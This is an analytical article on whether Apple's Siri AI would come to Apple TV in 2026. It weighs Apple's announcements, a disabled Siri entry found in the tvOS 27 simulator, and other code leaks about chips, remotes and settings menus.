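# Siri AI in tvOS 27: the August 2026 code find and which Apple TV boxes could run it

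## What Apple announced in June 2026 and what it left out

On 13 October 2026, Apple (2026) announced a new Apple TV 4K with Siri AI, the rebuilt, conversational version of its voice assistant, with sales to begin on 13 November. On 13 November, it also released tvOS 27.2.1, which brought Siri AI to the 2021 and 2022 Apple TV 4K boxes (Hardy, 2026, *Update your Apple TV 4K now to add Siri AI*; Tsai, 2026, *tvOS 27.2.1*).

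The Apple TV 4K is a small box that plugs into a television and runs streaming apps, games and home controls on an operating system called tvOS. When Apple introduced Siri AI in June 2026, it offered the assistant for most of its products but did not mention the Apple TV box. Owners and reporters therefore spent the summer trying to work out from code, leaks and chip specifications whether the assistant would come to Apple TV, and whether the boxes people already owned could run it.

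### Siri AI and the models behind it

Apple (2026) presented Siri AI on 8 June 2026, the day of the keynote at its Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC), where it previews new operating systems each year. Siri AI can answer questions using information from the web and handle follow-up questions. It can also search the user's own messages, emails and photos, for instance for a restaurant that a friend recommended or a hotel confirmation number, which Apple calls personal context understanding. It can answer questions about whatever is on the screen, which Apple calls onscreen awareness, and it can act inside apps, for example by drafting an email or editing and sharing a set of photos. A separate Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them through iCloud, so a user can start one on a Mac and continue it on an iPhone. Apple also announced tools for writing, proofreading and asking about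 images.

All of this depends on Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its set of generative AI models and features. Some of the models are on-device, meaning they run on the device's own chip and memory. Others run on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for requests that a device does not handle itself. Apple says these servers do not store users' personal data or make it accessible to anyone, including Apple. In a second release the same day, Apple (2026) added that it had built the models in a collaboration with Google that involved its Gemini models.

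Researchers at Apple describe a family of five models, two for devices and three for servers. The smaller on-device model has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The larger has 20 billion, which it keeps in flash storage, and it loads only the 1 to 4 billion that each request needs into working memory. As of June, the larger model required an iPhone Air, an iPhone 17 Pro or Pro Max, a Vision Pro headset with an M5 chip, or a newer iPad or Mac with at least 12 GB of memory. On those devices it gives Siri more expressive voices and more accurate dictation. The rest of Siri AI does not require the larger model, so Apple could offer the assistant on many more products.

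### The June device list

Apple gave the list at the end of the release. Siri AI and Apple Intelligence would work on:

- iPhone 16 models or later, iPhone 15 Pro and iPhone 15 Pro Max
- iPad mini with the A17 Pro chip, and iPads with an M1 chip or later
- MacBook Neo, and Macs with an M1 chip or later
- Apple Vision Pro
- Apple Watch Series 9 or later, Ultra 2 or later, and SE 3, "when paired with an Apple Intelligence-enabled iPhone nearby"

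The list includes neither Apple TV nor HomePod, Apple's smart speaker. The release on Apple Intelligence has the same list. So does a third release, Apple's *WWDC26* (2026), an overview of the whole event. The omission is more noticeable there because the photograph at the top includes an Apple TV and the release names tvOS 27 among the six operating systems Apple was previewing. For Siri AI, it names only iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Vision Pro.

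Apple's wording leaves unclear whether the requirement for a nearby iPhone covers all three watch lines or only the last, the SE 3. The broader reading is probably right, because a footnote in Apple's release on Apple Intelligence requires the same kind of paired iPhone with all three lines for an exercise feature called Workout Buddy. Apple did not explain what work the phone does. But the requirement meant that a product could be on the list without supporting Siri AI by itself, as long as a more capable device was nearby. Judging an Apple TV only by its chip leaves out that possibility.

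Apple also named the watches that would run Siri AI before developers could test it on them. Testing began on 8 June for iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro, while Apple promised Siri AI for the watch in "a future watchOS 27 beta", a test version issued before release. In the same notes, Apple said the assistant would be unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the European Union at first, and in China while it worked through regulatory requirements. It neither promised Siri AI for tvOS nor ruled it out.

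### What tvOS 27 did bring

Apple's keynote barely mentioned the Apple TV. According to iDrop News' *Is There Anything New in tvOS 27?* (2026), the word "tvOS" came up once, when Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, listed the company's platforms. The new features appeared briefly on a crowded slide. MacRumors' *Apple Announces tvOS 27 With These New Features* (2026) lists a redesigned Podcasts app, smoother app launches and animations, faster AirPlay connections (AirPlay sends video and sound from one Apple device to another), a more responsive Control Center, larger text, AppleCare warranty details in the settings and "smart downloads", which Apple did not explain. iDrop News found a few more on the slide, including support for 4K recordings from home cameras and a quicker start to playback in Apple Music, but cautioned that some of these might not reach every platform.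 Apple published preview pages for its other systems but not for tvOS 27.

In May, Apple had announced subtitles that a device generates by speech recognition when a video has none, and it named Apple TV among the products that would get them, according to Cult of Mac's *Will your Apple TV run tvOS 27?* (2026). So Apple was not generally reluctant to announce on-device AI features for the existing boxes.

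The other item was a line in the tvOS 27 developer notes about HomeKit Secure Video, Apple's service for recording from home security cameras, for which an Apple TV can act as the hub. Apple wrote that, with Apple Intelligence turned on in the Home app, recordings would be processed on-device and on Private Cloud Compute to generate descriptions of the footage and make it searchable. AppleInsider's *tvOS 27 sneaks out with redesigned Podcasts app, AI subtitle generation* treated this as a feature of Apple Home on tvOS 27. Gizmodo's *Apple TVs Will Get tvOS 27 Later This Year* (2026) was more careful, saying that the processing might not happen on an Apple TV and that the line did not necessarily mean Apple Intelligence was coming to tvOS. Gizmodo's reading fits the wording better, since "on-device" does not specify which device. Still, the note mentioned Apple Intelligence in Apple's own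 tvOS documentation, on a day when the company's press releases did not connect the two.

### Which boxes count as current

tvOS 27 also ended support for two older boxes, the Apple TV HD of 2015 and the first Apple TV 4K of 2017. MacRumors' *tvOS 27 Drops Support for Two Apple TV Models* (2026) took this from Apple's documentation, which gives the requirement as an Apple TV 4K of the second generation or later. That leaves the second generation, from 2021, and the third, from 2022, and in what follows "current boxes" means those two. In June only the 2022 model was still on sale.

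No earlier version of tvOS had dropped any box, so writers speculated about what the cut-off meant. Scott Younker, in Tom's Guide's *tvOS 27 cuts off two Apple TV devices* (2026), took it as a possible sign that new hardware was finally coming. iDrop News suggested that the new camera processing might help explain it, but wondered why Apple still supported the 2021 box, whose A12 chip dates from 2018.

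On Apple's phones, support for iOS 27 did not guarantee support for Siri AI. Apple had tested the speed of iOS 27 on an iPhone 11 Pro Max, which is several generations too old for Siri AI. An Apple TV box could likewise run tvOS 27 for years and keep the old assistant.

### "One Siri"

About a week after the keynote, Matt Evans interviewed two members of Apple's watch team for TechRadar's *It’s the most convenient way to interact with Siri*. One of them, David Clark, senior director of watchOS software engineering, said the team had wanted Siri to be "a singular and consistent experience" on the watch and the phone, and that it should feel like "one Siri" with access to the user's data. In his example, he is shopping for groceries with his hands full and asks the watch for a recipe's ingredients, then later opens the same list on his phone.

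Ryan Christoffel applied Clark's remark to more than watches in 9to5Mac's *Apple just said the thing about Siri that we’ve long wanted*. He noted that the old Siri could do different things on an iPhone, a HomePod, a Mac and an Apple TV, which owners of several devices found maddening. He took Clark to mean that Siri AI would be the same on all compatible hardware, and he called for new HomePods and a new Apple TV. In August, after a disabled Siri entry turned up in tvOS 27, Christoffel contrasted the quotation with Apple's omission of the HomePod and Apple TV in 9to5Mac's *tvOS 27 to add Siri AI for Apple TV 4K*. Another August article, 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 reveals Apple TV 4K, HomePod may get powerful new features*, called their absence "especially curious" given the message about consistency. Going by Apple's announcements alone, both products would have stayed on the old Siri.

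The tension was real, but Clark's quotation is only partial evidence of it. He works on the watch, Evans had asked about the watch, and his answer compares a watch with a phone. He made no commitment about televisions. In the same interview, his colleague Cait Dooley, a product marketing manager, explained why five older watches would not get watchOS 27 or Siri AI. She said the new features work best with the processing power of the Series 9 and later, the Ultra 2 and later and the SE 3. Together, the two answers suggest that Apple intends one Siri for every device that is fast enough, and an Apple TV might or might not qualify.

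### How much the silence was worth

Apple's published lists of 8 June contained mistakes. iPhone in Canada's *These Popular Apple Watches Won’t Get the watchOS 27 Update* (2026) reported, based on the company's watchOS 27 page, that the update would support the Series 10 and Series 11 but not the Series 9. Apple's press releases of the same day include the Series 9, and Dooley later named it as supported. The releases also contradict one another on whether watch owners in the European Union would get Siri AI at first. A product's absence from one Apple page was therefore weak evidence that it would not be supported. Apple TV, however, was missing from three releases and the keynote, and hardly anyone took that for a mistake.

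The common explanation for Apple's silence about Siri AI on Apple TV was that the company had a new box coming and didn't want to discuss it early. Christoffel had long assumed that Siri AI would reach Apple TV and HomePod in the fall, and that Apple was keeping quiet because the feature would be exclusive to unreleased hardware. BGR's *Everything New Coming To tvOS 27 For Apple TV Users* (2026) made much the same guess about why the list of features was so short. Bloomberg's *Apple’s AI Reboot Sets Stage for New Devices After Shaky Start* (2026) described the event as groundwork for a new generation of products. If a new box was on the way, Apple would have said nothing about its assistant in June whether or not the assistant was ready, so the silence was very weak evidence about whether Siri AI would come to Apple TV at all.

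The omission was somewhat stronger evidence against the current boxes, because Apple could have listed the 2021 and 2022 models without revealing that a successor existed. It had also just shown with the watch that it would name a product before the software was ready for testing. Leaving the boxes out was therefore a mild reason to think they would not get Siri AI. 9to5Mac's guide to the public betas drew that conclusion, expecting the assistant to need more powerful hardware. But Apple may simply have wanted to keep the new box's main attraction off the old ones until the new one was on sale. Siri AI and the new box both arrived on 13 November, which fits that motive but does not prove it. Apple had also left itself room to change its plans by stating in the overview release that features were "subject to change". As late as August, eWeek's *Apple TV 4K Rumors Point to A17 Pro* said only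 that it remained unclear whether current models would ever get the assistant.

In June, Cult of Mac advised readers whose boxes could not run tvOS 27 to wait for the expected new model, because the 2022 box might not get the Apple Intelligence features due in the fall. That advice was sensible given what Apple had published, but a reader who bought the 2022 box anyway could have had Siri AI by mid-November.

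## The Siri entry that 9to5Mac found in tvOS 27

On 18 August 2026, ten weeks after Apple left Apple TV off its list of devices for Siri AI, Ryan Christoffel reported in 9to5Mac that the assistant had appeared in test software for tvOS 27. He had found one entry in a list of apps and could not open it, but the headline confidently stated that tvOS 27 was going to add Siri AI.

On a Mac running macOS 27, Christoffel used Xcode, Apple's program for writing and testing apps, to open Device Hub, which can run a simulated Apple TV in a window. Its list of apps for tvOS 27 included an item named Siri, with the identifier com.apple.campo. The list for tvOS 26, the previous year's version, had no Siri item. When he tried to open the item, Campo.app, he got an error message that began "Denying open-application request" and gave the reason as "Disabled (App 'com.apple.campo' is not enabled)".

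Christoffel never saw Siri AI running on a real or simulated Apple TV, but the evidence that the entry exists is solid. The headline called it a leak, but the entry was in software that Apple had given to developers, and any of them could repeat the check. It is less clear how much can be concluded from the entry.

### What Device Hub displays

The WWDC talk *Get the most out of Device Hub* (ElDesouky and Marks, 2026) introduced Device Hub as a new app that ships alongside Xcode 27 and works with both real devices and simulators. Its Apps panel lets developers install, remove and manage apps on the selected device.

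They referred viewers to a 2019 Apple talk, *Getting the Most Out of Simulator*, for an explanation of how simulators work. In it, the Apple engineer Russ Bishop starts by describing the two layers of an operating system. The kernel manages the hardware and shares out memory among programs. Above it is the "userspace", which contains background services, libraries of shared code and the apps themselves. A tvOS simulator is the tvOS userspace running on the Mac's kernel, with its own services, libraries and apps isolated from the Mac's.

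The Mac that Christoffel used was running macOS 27, which has its own Siri app, but Device Hub is unlikely to have picked up the Mac's copy, given the isolation Bishop describes. The comparison with tvOS 26 makes this even less likely, since a Mac app would probably have appeared in both lists.

But Apple builds the simulator's version of tvOS separately, to run on a Mac's processor, so the entry showed only what Apple had put into the simulator. The beta for real boxes very likely contained the same component, but Christoffel did not report looking there. Device Hub offers the same tools for physical devices, so connecting an Apple TV running the beta would have been a natural way to check.

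Christoffel cautioned that the list includes system functions as well as the apps a user sees, so "Siri" might never have an icon on the television's home screen. In the 2019 talk, Bishop's colleague Tracy told developers that they could use Siri on every simulated platform, including tvOS. If that was still true of tvOS 26, the old assistant worked in its simulator without an entry in the list, and the new entry was for something else.

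### Tracing the codename

The identifier is the main reason to think that this other component was Siri AI. Apple's developer glossary entry *bundle ID* defines such a label as a unique identifier for a single app throughout the system. Developers write it like a web address in reverse. The "com.apple" part marks the component as Apple's, and "campo" is the name Apple chose for it.

Ordinary users rarely see these labels, so Apple has little reason to match them to the names it advertises. In Apple's published list for iPhone and iPad administrators, Wallet is com.apple.Passbook, Watch is com.apple.Bridge and Invites is com.apple.rsvp. A codename in a finished app's identifier would therefore not be unusual. But the list does not include the Siri app, so it does not settle what "campo" stands for.

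Christoffel attributed the codename "campos" for Siri AI only to "prior reporting". Mark Gurman of Bloomberg had reported it on 21 January 2026. Daring Fireball's *Gurman Scoops ‘Campos’, Apple’s Codename for a Chatbot-Based Siri* (2026) credited him with the scoop the same day. The opening paragraphs of his report appear in Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Revamp Siri as Built-In Chatbot to Fend Off OpenAI* (2026), and the full text is in The Star's *Apple to revamp Siri as a built-in iPhone, Mac chatbot* (2026).

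Gurman, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan, wrote that Apple was turning Siri into a chatbot code-named Campos, which it aimed to unveil at WWDC in June and release in September. The chatbot would search the web, draw on the user's personal data, analyze what was on the screen and rely on a model developed by Google's Gemini team. Apple declined to comment. Siri AI, the assistant Apple announced in June, fits this description closely enough to leave little doubt that it is the same project.

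The identifier lacks the "s" in "Campos", the spelling Gurman first used. Christoffel did not explain the difference, but iDrop News' *Siri's Next Act* had explained in March that Gurman later dropped the "s". The identifier matches his corrected spelling exactly.

The name "Campo" is the strongest link in the argument. Gurman published it months before there was a tvOS 27 beta, so he could not have taken it from there. The same entry also contains the name Siri, which makes a coincidence less likely than if "Campo", an ordinary word in Spanish and Italian, had appeared alone.

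It is less clear how much of Siri AI the name "Campo" covers. iDrop News used it for the whole update, while AppleInsider's *iOS 27 will finally get that long awaited Siri update*, a summary of the same Bloomberg report, used it for the standalone Siri app. Christoffel's entry was fairly good evidence for a Siri app on Apple TV if AppleInsider was right, but if iDrop News was right, the entry might be only the part of the system that responds to the Siri button on the remote. Checking the Siri app's identifier on an iPhone running the iOS 27 beta would have helped settle this, but Christoffel did not mention doing so.

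The January article gave no reason to expect Siri AI on Apple TV. It named the iPhone, iPad and Mac, and mentioned "TV" only in a list of Apple apps that the new Siri would work inside, and that app also runs on iPhones. Gurman's later reporting did give a reason. According to eWeek, he wrote that a new Apple TV with a processor able to support Siri AI was nearly ready for the fall. Christoffel argued that the codename identified the component, and that finding it in tvOS suggested Apple meant to bring the component to Apple TV.

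### A new entry, switched off

Christoffel's comparison showed that the entry was new since tvOS 26, but he did not report checking the earlier betas of tvOS 27, so it is unclear when in the summer Apple added it. A day later, eWeek placed the find in the sixth beta. If the entry had been there since the first beta in June, Apple was already preparing the component while leaving Apple TV off its lists. If Apple added it in August, that would suggest more recent work and perhaps an approaching launch.

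Bishop explained that launching an app in a simulator means asking the system to start the app with a particular bundle identifier, just as tapping its icon would. Christoffel evidently made such a request. The error message named Campo.app and gave "Disabled" as the reason for the denial, so the app was probably present but switched off. A missing or broken app should have produced a different error.

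As for why Apple had switched it off, there are at least four possibilities:

- Apple had not finished the tvOS version, or wanted to keep it hidden until an announcement.
- Siri AI was waiting for a new Apple TV, and Apple would turn it on only for that model.
- The component was off in the simulator but would work on a real box. Apple's *Running your app on simulated or physical devices* warns developers that some hardware-specific features might not be available in a simulator.
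- Apple had no plans for it on tvOS. The company's operating systems share a great deal of code, and a component written for the iPhone could have ended up in tvOS as a by-product, with the switch left off because nothing there needed it.

The last of these is the problem for Christoffel's argument, and the comparison with tvOS 26 doesn't rule it out. Siri AI was new on every Apple platform in 2026, so code carried over from iOS by accident would also have appeared in tvOS 27 but not in tvOS 26.

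Still, a by-product seems the less likely explanation. Siri is the only addition to the list that Christoffel mentioned, whereas a general spillover from iOS might have brought other unfamiliar apps with it. Apple TV also already had a Siri, with a button for it on the remote, so it was an obvious place for the replacement. eWeek noted that an earlier tvOS 27 beta had contained references to the new Siri in the setup process for HomePod, which makes the disabled entry harder to dismiss as an accident.

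### From a beta to a release

Christoffel expected Siri AI to debut on tvOS "this fall". Even if Apple did intend to release it, the company also had to finish on time, and its record with Siri was poor.

At WWDC in 2024, Apple demonstrated a more personal Siri that could use the owner's data and the content of the screen. It missed its expected debut in iOS 18.4. In January 2026, Gurman expected the features in iOS 26.4, but in March iDrop News wrote that Apple still had nothing ready to ship. Apple had never mentioned the disabled component in tvOS 27, so it was even less of a commitment than the features Apple had shown publicly.

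Apple also makes software that it never means to release. Gurman described an app called Veritas, which turned the new Siri engine into a text chatbot so that employees could test it. Apple kept Veritas inside the company but included com.apple.campo in software it gave to outside developers, so the Siri entry is better evidence of a planned release than Veritas was, though far from a guarantee.

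Apple can also decide to release something it had planned to keep internal. Gurman's January article said that Apple was testing a standalone Siri app but did not intend to offer it to customers. By March he was reporting that Apple might release one after all. In June, MacRumors' *Apple Unveils All-New Siri App Across iOS 27 and macOS Golden Gate* (2026) reported that Apple had announced the app.

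One good reason to expect Siri AI on Apple TV in the fall was that most of the work was already done. By 19 August, as eWeek pointed out, the assistant was in public beta on other devices. Apple still had to do the work specific to Apple TV, where eWeek identified one substantial problem. Siri AI uses a person's messages, emails and photos to answer questions, but a household shares its Apple TV. Apple would have to decide whose data the assistant could use and how to keep each person's data separate. This could delay the release or lead Apple to leave out some of the personal features at first.

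Based on the August evidence, Apple was likely preparing Siri AI for tvOS, and the feature was somewhat more likely than not to arrive before the end of the year.

### Why a simulator could not settle the question about older boxes

Many owners cared more about whether Siri AI would come to their own Apple TV than whether it would come to tvOS at all. They could not tell from the entry, because of the way simulators work.

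Bishop stressed that a simulator is "not an emulator", which would imitate another machine's processor. Apple's simulators run code that Apple has built for the Mac's own chip, and they do not apply the memory and processor limits of the device they represent. In his example, a simulated iPhone on a Mac Pro with a terabyte of memory can use the whole terabyte, which would fail on a real iPhone X.

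A simulated Apple TV likewise has neither the A12 chip of the 2021 box nor the A15 of the 2022 box. If Campo.app had opened and called an on-device model, the model would have been running on a Mac, and Apple already supported Siri AI on every Mac with an M1 chip or later. Even a perfect demonstration in Device Hub would therefore not have shown whether an A12 was fast enough or had enough memory.

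The failure to open was just as uninformative, because the error message referred to a disabled app and did not mention memory, speed or an unsupported chip. Apple says simulators "don't replicate the performance or features of a physical device". Its *Device Hub* documentation page recommends using real hardware to investigate performance or test anything that depends on hardware.

A developer who creates a simulator chooses a device type as well as an operating system, so Apple's software could in principle enable a feature on one simulated model and disable it on another. If Campo.app had opened on a simulated 2022 Apple TV but not on a 2021 one, that would have been a clue about Apple's intentions. Christoffel did not say which model he was simulating or whether he tried more than one. Even if the app had failed to open on both, that would have shown only that Apple had it turned off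 for those models in August.

### How 9to5Mac and eWeek read it

Christoffel was mostly careful to separate what he saw from what he inferred. In the body of the article, he took the new entry and the codename as a strong sign that Siri AI would debut in tvOS 27 in the fall. He called a dedicated Siri app possible but "not guaranteed", and wrote that he did not know whether any of the new features would reach existing hardware. He also thought it a "safe bet" that Apple would use Siri AI to sell a new Apple TV 4K. That was a reasonable guess, but it depended on his expectation that a new box was coming, which nothing in the app list supported.

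The exception is near the top, where he restated his old assumption that Siri AI would arrive in the fall, but only on unreleased hardware, and wrote that the new evidence "seemingly confirms that", at least for Apple TV. The evidence supported a fall arrival but had no bearing on whether Siri AI would be limited to new hardware. He more or less acknowledged this a few paragraphs later, when he said it was unknown whether existing hardware would support it. A reader who stopped early could easily have wrongly concluded that the code find counted against the 2021 and 2022 boxes.

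eWeek accepted most of the same chain. It reported that the entry was absent from tvOS 26 and that the identifier "has been associated with" Apple's new Siri, and it described the find as adding to reports that Apple was preparing Siri AI for the box. It parted from 9to5Mac at the last step. Because the component was disabled, eWeek wrote, its presence did not confirm that Siri AI would ship on Apple TV. The code showed that Apple was "laying groundwork" related to Siri, without confirming which features a new box would have. T3's *Siri AI "confirmed" for Apple TV after references found in tvOS 27* went the other way, although it kept the decisive word in quotation marks.

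eWeek's wording was the most accurate of the three. But "does not confirm" would be true of almost any trace found before an announcement, and it gives a reader little idea of the odds. An exact match with a codename that Gurman had published months earlier, on an entry that also bore the name Siri, was good evidence that Apple was working on the assistant for tvOS. Christoffel's "strongly suggests" was fair for that much, and a little too strong for the timing.

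## Other traces in Apple's software, June to October 2026

The disabled Siri entry was one of several traces of unannounced products found in Apple's software in 2026. The others ranged from HomePod setup text in June to an Apple Intelligence setting in October. Most concerned a new Apple TV or were as consistent with a new model as with the current boxes. The main exception was a menu that appeared in late August, but the site that reported it thought support for existing boxes was unlikely.

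### HomePod setup text in the second beta

Apple gave developers the second beta of tvOS 27 on 22 June. Filipe Espósito of Macworld found that its new code for setting up a HomePod referred to the next-generation Siri powered by Apple Intelligence. The code did not show how the features would work, but he concluded that Apple was "actively preparing tvOS and HomePod software for Siri AI integration", as Christoffel reported in *tvOS 27 beta code references Siri AI for HomePod, Apple TV*. Apple added Siri AI to tvOS in November.

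Still, text about setting up a speaker is only indirect evidence about Apple TV. Apple builds the software for both products from the same code. iClarified's *Apple Seeds Second Betas of tvOS 27, visionOS 27* (2026) lists a single build number, 24J5305f, for the tvOS and HomePod betas released that day. Text meant only for a HomePod could therefore appear in tvOS even if Apple had no plans for Siri AI on Apple TV. iThinkDifferent's *tvOS 27 Beta 2 Code Confirms Siri AI Is Coming* (2026) was too confident in using "confirms" in a headline that covered both products. MacTrast's *tvOS 27 Beta Code Indicates Siri AI Is Coming to HomePod* used the more accurate "indicates" and pointed out that the code did not identify which Siri AI features might come.

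According to MacDailyNews' *tvOS 27 beta leaks strong evidence* (2026), the first beta, from 8 June, included several Apple Intelligence frameworks (packages of code that apps and the system share), and tvOS 26 had none of these. Apple Intelligence had been part of iOS since 2024, so frameworks that were simply carried over from the iPhone should already have been in tvOS 26. Their absence there suggests that Apple added them to tvOS 27 on purpose. The comparison with tvOS 26 is therefore more useful here than it was for com.apple.campo, the disabled Siri entry.

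But Apple could have added the frameworks for something other than Siri, since the generated subtitles or the processing of home camera recordings might have needed some of the same code. The frameworks were good evidence that Apple wanted some kind of AI on tvOS, but weaker evidence that it wanted the new assistant there.

The betas also contained references to the N1, Apple's own wireless chip, which until then had appeared only in recent iPhones and iPads. Neither current Apple TV has an N1, so MacDailyNews took the references as a strong sign of new hardware. New hardware did follow, but the references could have been for a different product. iThinkDifferent also expected the N1 in a new HomePod mini, and expected Apple's planned home hub, a small screen for controlling the house, to run a version of tvOS.

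MacDailyNews also concluded that the new assistant would come to future products because current ones were too weak, noting that the 2022 Apple TV has an A15 chip and only 4 GB of memory. Nothing in the reported code supported this conclusion, since Espósito's find did not show whether Siri AI would run on old boxes, new ones or both. The November update proved MacDailyNews wrong about Apple TV.

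### A label for a new remote

On 17 August, the day before Christoffel reported the Siri entry, Apple issued the release candidate of macOS 26.7, a nearly final version of an update to the previous year's Mac system. Tom's Guide reported that it contained references to at least 14 unreleased products and credited the discovery to Aaron Perris, a MacRumors contributor who searches Apple's code for signs of future devices. Some of the codenames had appeared in earlier updates and others were new, according to MacRumors' *macOS Tahoe 26.7 is Full of References to Unreleased Apple Products* (2026).

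One of the references was ATVRemote1,5. Juli Clover of MacRumors wrote that it appeared to be a new Apple TV remote, which fitted an earlier report by Mark Gurman of Bloomberg that the remote might change slightly. A day later, MacRumors' *New Apple TV to Come With Upgraded Siri Remote* stated more firmly that the remote was new, but said the code did not reveal any specific changes. It also said Apple was expected to unveil the box in September or October.

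This was about as much as anyone could infer from the label, and it was correct. Apple announced a new box and a new Siri Remote on 13 October. The remote works with Precision Finding, a feature that guides people to a lost item. In *New Apple TV 4K to have upgraded Siri Remote, per leak*, Christoffel had guessed in August that Apple might make the remote easier to find, perhaps with the short-range radio chip from its AirTag 2 tracker. It was a good guess, but he based it on what owners often asked for. The label ATVRemote1,5 didn't show what Apple had changed.

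In 2017, reporters had inferred more from the code for a remote, with worse results. Shortly before Apple announced the first Apple TV 4K, near-final copies of iOS 11 and tvOS 11 leaked. The developer Guilherme Rambo found the phrases "actuator calibration", "force calibration" and "Vibe Waveforms" in the code. An actuator is a part that produces movement, such as the motor that makes a phone vibrate. AppleInsider's *Apple TV 4K may sport new Siri Remote with haptic feedback* took the phrases to mean that the new remote would vibrate in response to the user. MacRumors' *New 4K Apple TV Could Feature Revamped Siri Remote With Haptic Feedback* (2017) added that it might do so when, for example, someone activated Siri or browsed a menu. Apple introduced the box the next day and did not mention haptic feedback.

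The leak was genuine, and much of what people took from it was correct. 9to5Mac's *tvOS 11 firmware leak suggests ‘Apple TV 4K’ name* correctly reported the product's name and its support for high dynamic range and Dolby Vision, which both show a wider range of brightness and color. Developers also correctly worked out that the box would have 3 GB of memory. These details came from text written for customers or from plain descriptions of the hardware, whereas the haptics claim relied on a guess about what a few engineering terms were for. Apple may have tested a vibrating remote and abandoned it, or the terms may have belonged to code for another device.

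9to5Mac also noticed that the remote's internal model number had changed from B239 to B429 and that the new model had separate firmware, the software built into a device. It rightly cautioned that this could mean a new design or "just an internal change". The article reported no evidence in the code of Gigabit Ethernet, a faster wired connection, but the finished box had it. A missing reference is therefore also weak evidence, and that applies to 2026, when no one found code that named the 2021 or 2022 box as a Siri AI device.

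### The Apple Intelligence Report menu

In late August, an account called Apple Home Authority posted on X about a new menu in the iOS 27 version of Home, Apple's app for controlling household devices. The menu was called "Apple Intelligence Report" and applied to Apple TV and HomePod. On an iPhone, the report of that name lists the requests the phone has sent to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's AI servers. A similar report for an Apple TV would make sense only if the Apple TV, or something working through it, was going to use Apple Intelligence.

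Seeing the menu required an iPhone with iOS 27 and, as 9to5Mac explained on 26 August, an Apple TV or HomePod running the new beta. The next Apple TV was not yet on sale, so any member of the public who saw the menu for an Apple TV was using a 2021 or 2022 box. This makes the find more relevant to existing boxes than any other from that summer. Christoffel's Siri entry, by contrast, came from a simulated Apple TV on a Mac.

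9to5Mac called the menu a strong hint that Apple Intelligence was coming to Apple's home devices, probably in the fall and with new hardware. It added that the find might also mean some sort of AI support for existing devices, but thought this "less likely". The first conclusion was right for Apple TV, and the second possibility also came true less than three months later.

There were decent reasons to doubt it at the time. Apple might have shown the menu on every device running the new software, whatever the model, and planned to fill it with data only on a newer one. The menu could also have been for the home camera recordings, which Apple planned to process partly on Private Cloud Compute, and not for Siri at all. An existing Apple TV that helped with that work might need a report even if it kept the old assistant.

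Even so, 9to5Mac could have given the menu more weight. If the menu was for cameras, Apple was willing to connect an existing box to its AI servers, so the box would not need to run every model itself. That would remove one possible obstacle to Siri AI, though it would not show that Apple wanted to offer it. The prevailing view was more pessimistic. A week earlier, MacRumors' *Next Apple TV Rumored to Have Five New Features, Including Siri AI* (2026) had said that Siri AI would probably be limited to a new Apple TV with enough memory and processing power.

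### From A17 Pro to A19

Perris made two predictions, a year apart, about the chip in the new box. The first was wrong, and the second narrowed the choice to two chips, one of which Apple used.

In August 2025, Apple briefly made a file available with identifiers for many unreleased devices and chips, according to MacRumors' *Top Stories* (2025). Perris concluded that the next Apple TV would have an A17 Pro, the chip from the iPhone 15 Pro. He did not say which Apple software the details came from, as heise online's *Processor leaks* noted, so his conclusion was harder to check.

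The A17 Pro was a sensible choice. MacRumors' *New Apple TV Coming Later This Year With A17 Pro Chip* (2025) noted that the chip supports Apple Intelligence and that Apple was still making it for the iPad mini. MacRumors thought the new Apple TV might arrive that September or later in the year. Other writers used the prediction to speculate about features. iDownloadBlog's *Looks like the next Apple TV will be the biggest upgrade* (2025) listed console-quality games, viewing suggestions based on the owner's mood and a way to jump to the funny part of a film as possible features, though it labeled the list an extrapolation from rumors and code.

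No new Apple TV came out in 2025, but iThinkDifferent still listed the A17 Pro as the predicted chip in June 2026. On 19 August, MacRumors repeated Perris's finding but added that, after a wait of almost four years, Apple might use an A18 Pro or A19 Pro instead.

On 8 September, Perris reported a reference to an upcoming model called AppleTV18,1 and wrote that it implied an A19 or A19 Pro chip. MacRumors' *Next Apple TV's Chip Revealed in Latest Leak* attributed the find to Apple's code without naming a build, while Notebookcheck reported that it came from a tvOS 27 beta.

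AppleTV18,1 is a model identifier, Apple's internal label for a hardware model. It consists of a product family and two numbers. The number after the comma tells apart models that share the first number. On recent Apple TV boxes, the number before the comma has matched the one on iPhones with the same generation of chip:

| Apple TV 4K | Identifier | iPhones with the same first number | Chip in the box |
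|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd generation, 2021 | AppleTV11,1 | iPhone XS generation | A12 |
| 3rd generation, 2022 | AppleTV14,1 | iPhone 13 generation | A15 |
| 4th generation, 2026 | AppleTV18,1 | iPhone 17 generation | A19 |

In each case the first number is one less than the chip number, so 18 corresponds to an A19. A box with an A17 Pro should have been AppleTV16,1, since the iPhone 15 Pro identifiers also begin with 16. The September label was therefore direct evidence against the older prediction.

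An identifier in Apple's software can correctly indicate a device's hardware without indicating when it will be released. In September 2019, MacRumors' *New Apple TV With A12 Chip and 'One More Thing' Teased* (2019) confirmed that the label AppleTV11,1 appeared in an internal version of iOS 13, and correctly took it to mean an A12 chip. The article also presented the find as a hint of a new Apple TV around an event six days away, but Apple did not announce the box until April 2021.

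Apple also doesn't have to follow the rule, which fails for the 2017 box, AppleTV6,2. iPhone6,2 was a version of the iPhone 5s with an A7 chip, while the 2017 Apple TV had the far newer A10X. So before September 2026, the pattern in the table depended on only two boxes. It was still a fairly safe basis for a prediction, because both were recent and the numbers matched exactly.

The identifier did not show whether the box would have an A19 or an A19 Pro. The iPhone 17 line uses both chips, and all of its phones have identifiers beginning with 18, as Christoffel explained in *New Apple TV 4K will be more powerful upgrade than we thought*. Matching the whole identifier would have wrongly pointed to the A19 Pro, because iPhone18,1 is the iPhone 17 Pro, which has that chip. Christoffel wondered whether the Pro chip was more likely because the most advanced Siri AI features required it. That gave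 Apple a reason to choose it, but the identifier didn't show that Apple had.

The choice of chip also affected memory. MacRumors expected 8 GB with an A19 or 12 GB with an A19 Pro, compared with 4 GB in the 2022 box. Notebookcheck led with the higher figure, "possibly" three times as much as before. On 11 October, MacRumors' *Apple TV 4K Getting A19 Chip and a Potentially Easier-to-Find Siri Remote* (2026) repeated Gurman's report that Apple would use the standard A19, and Apple confirmed this two days later. On 29 October, MacRumors (2026) reported that a new version of Xcode showed the box had 8 GB.

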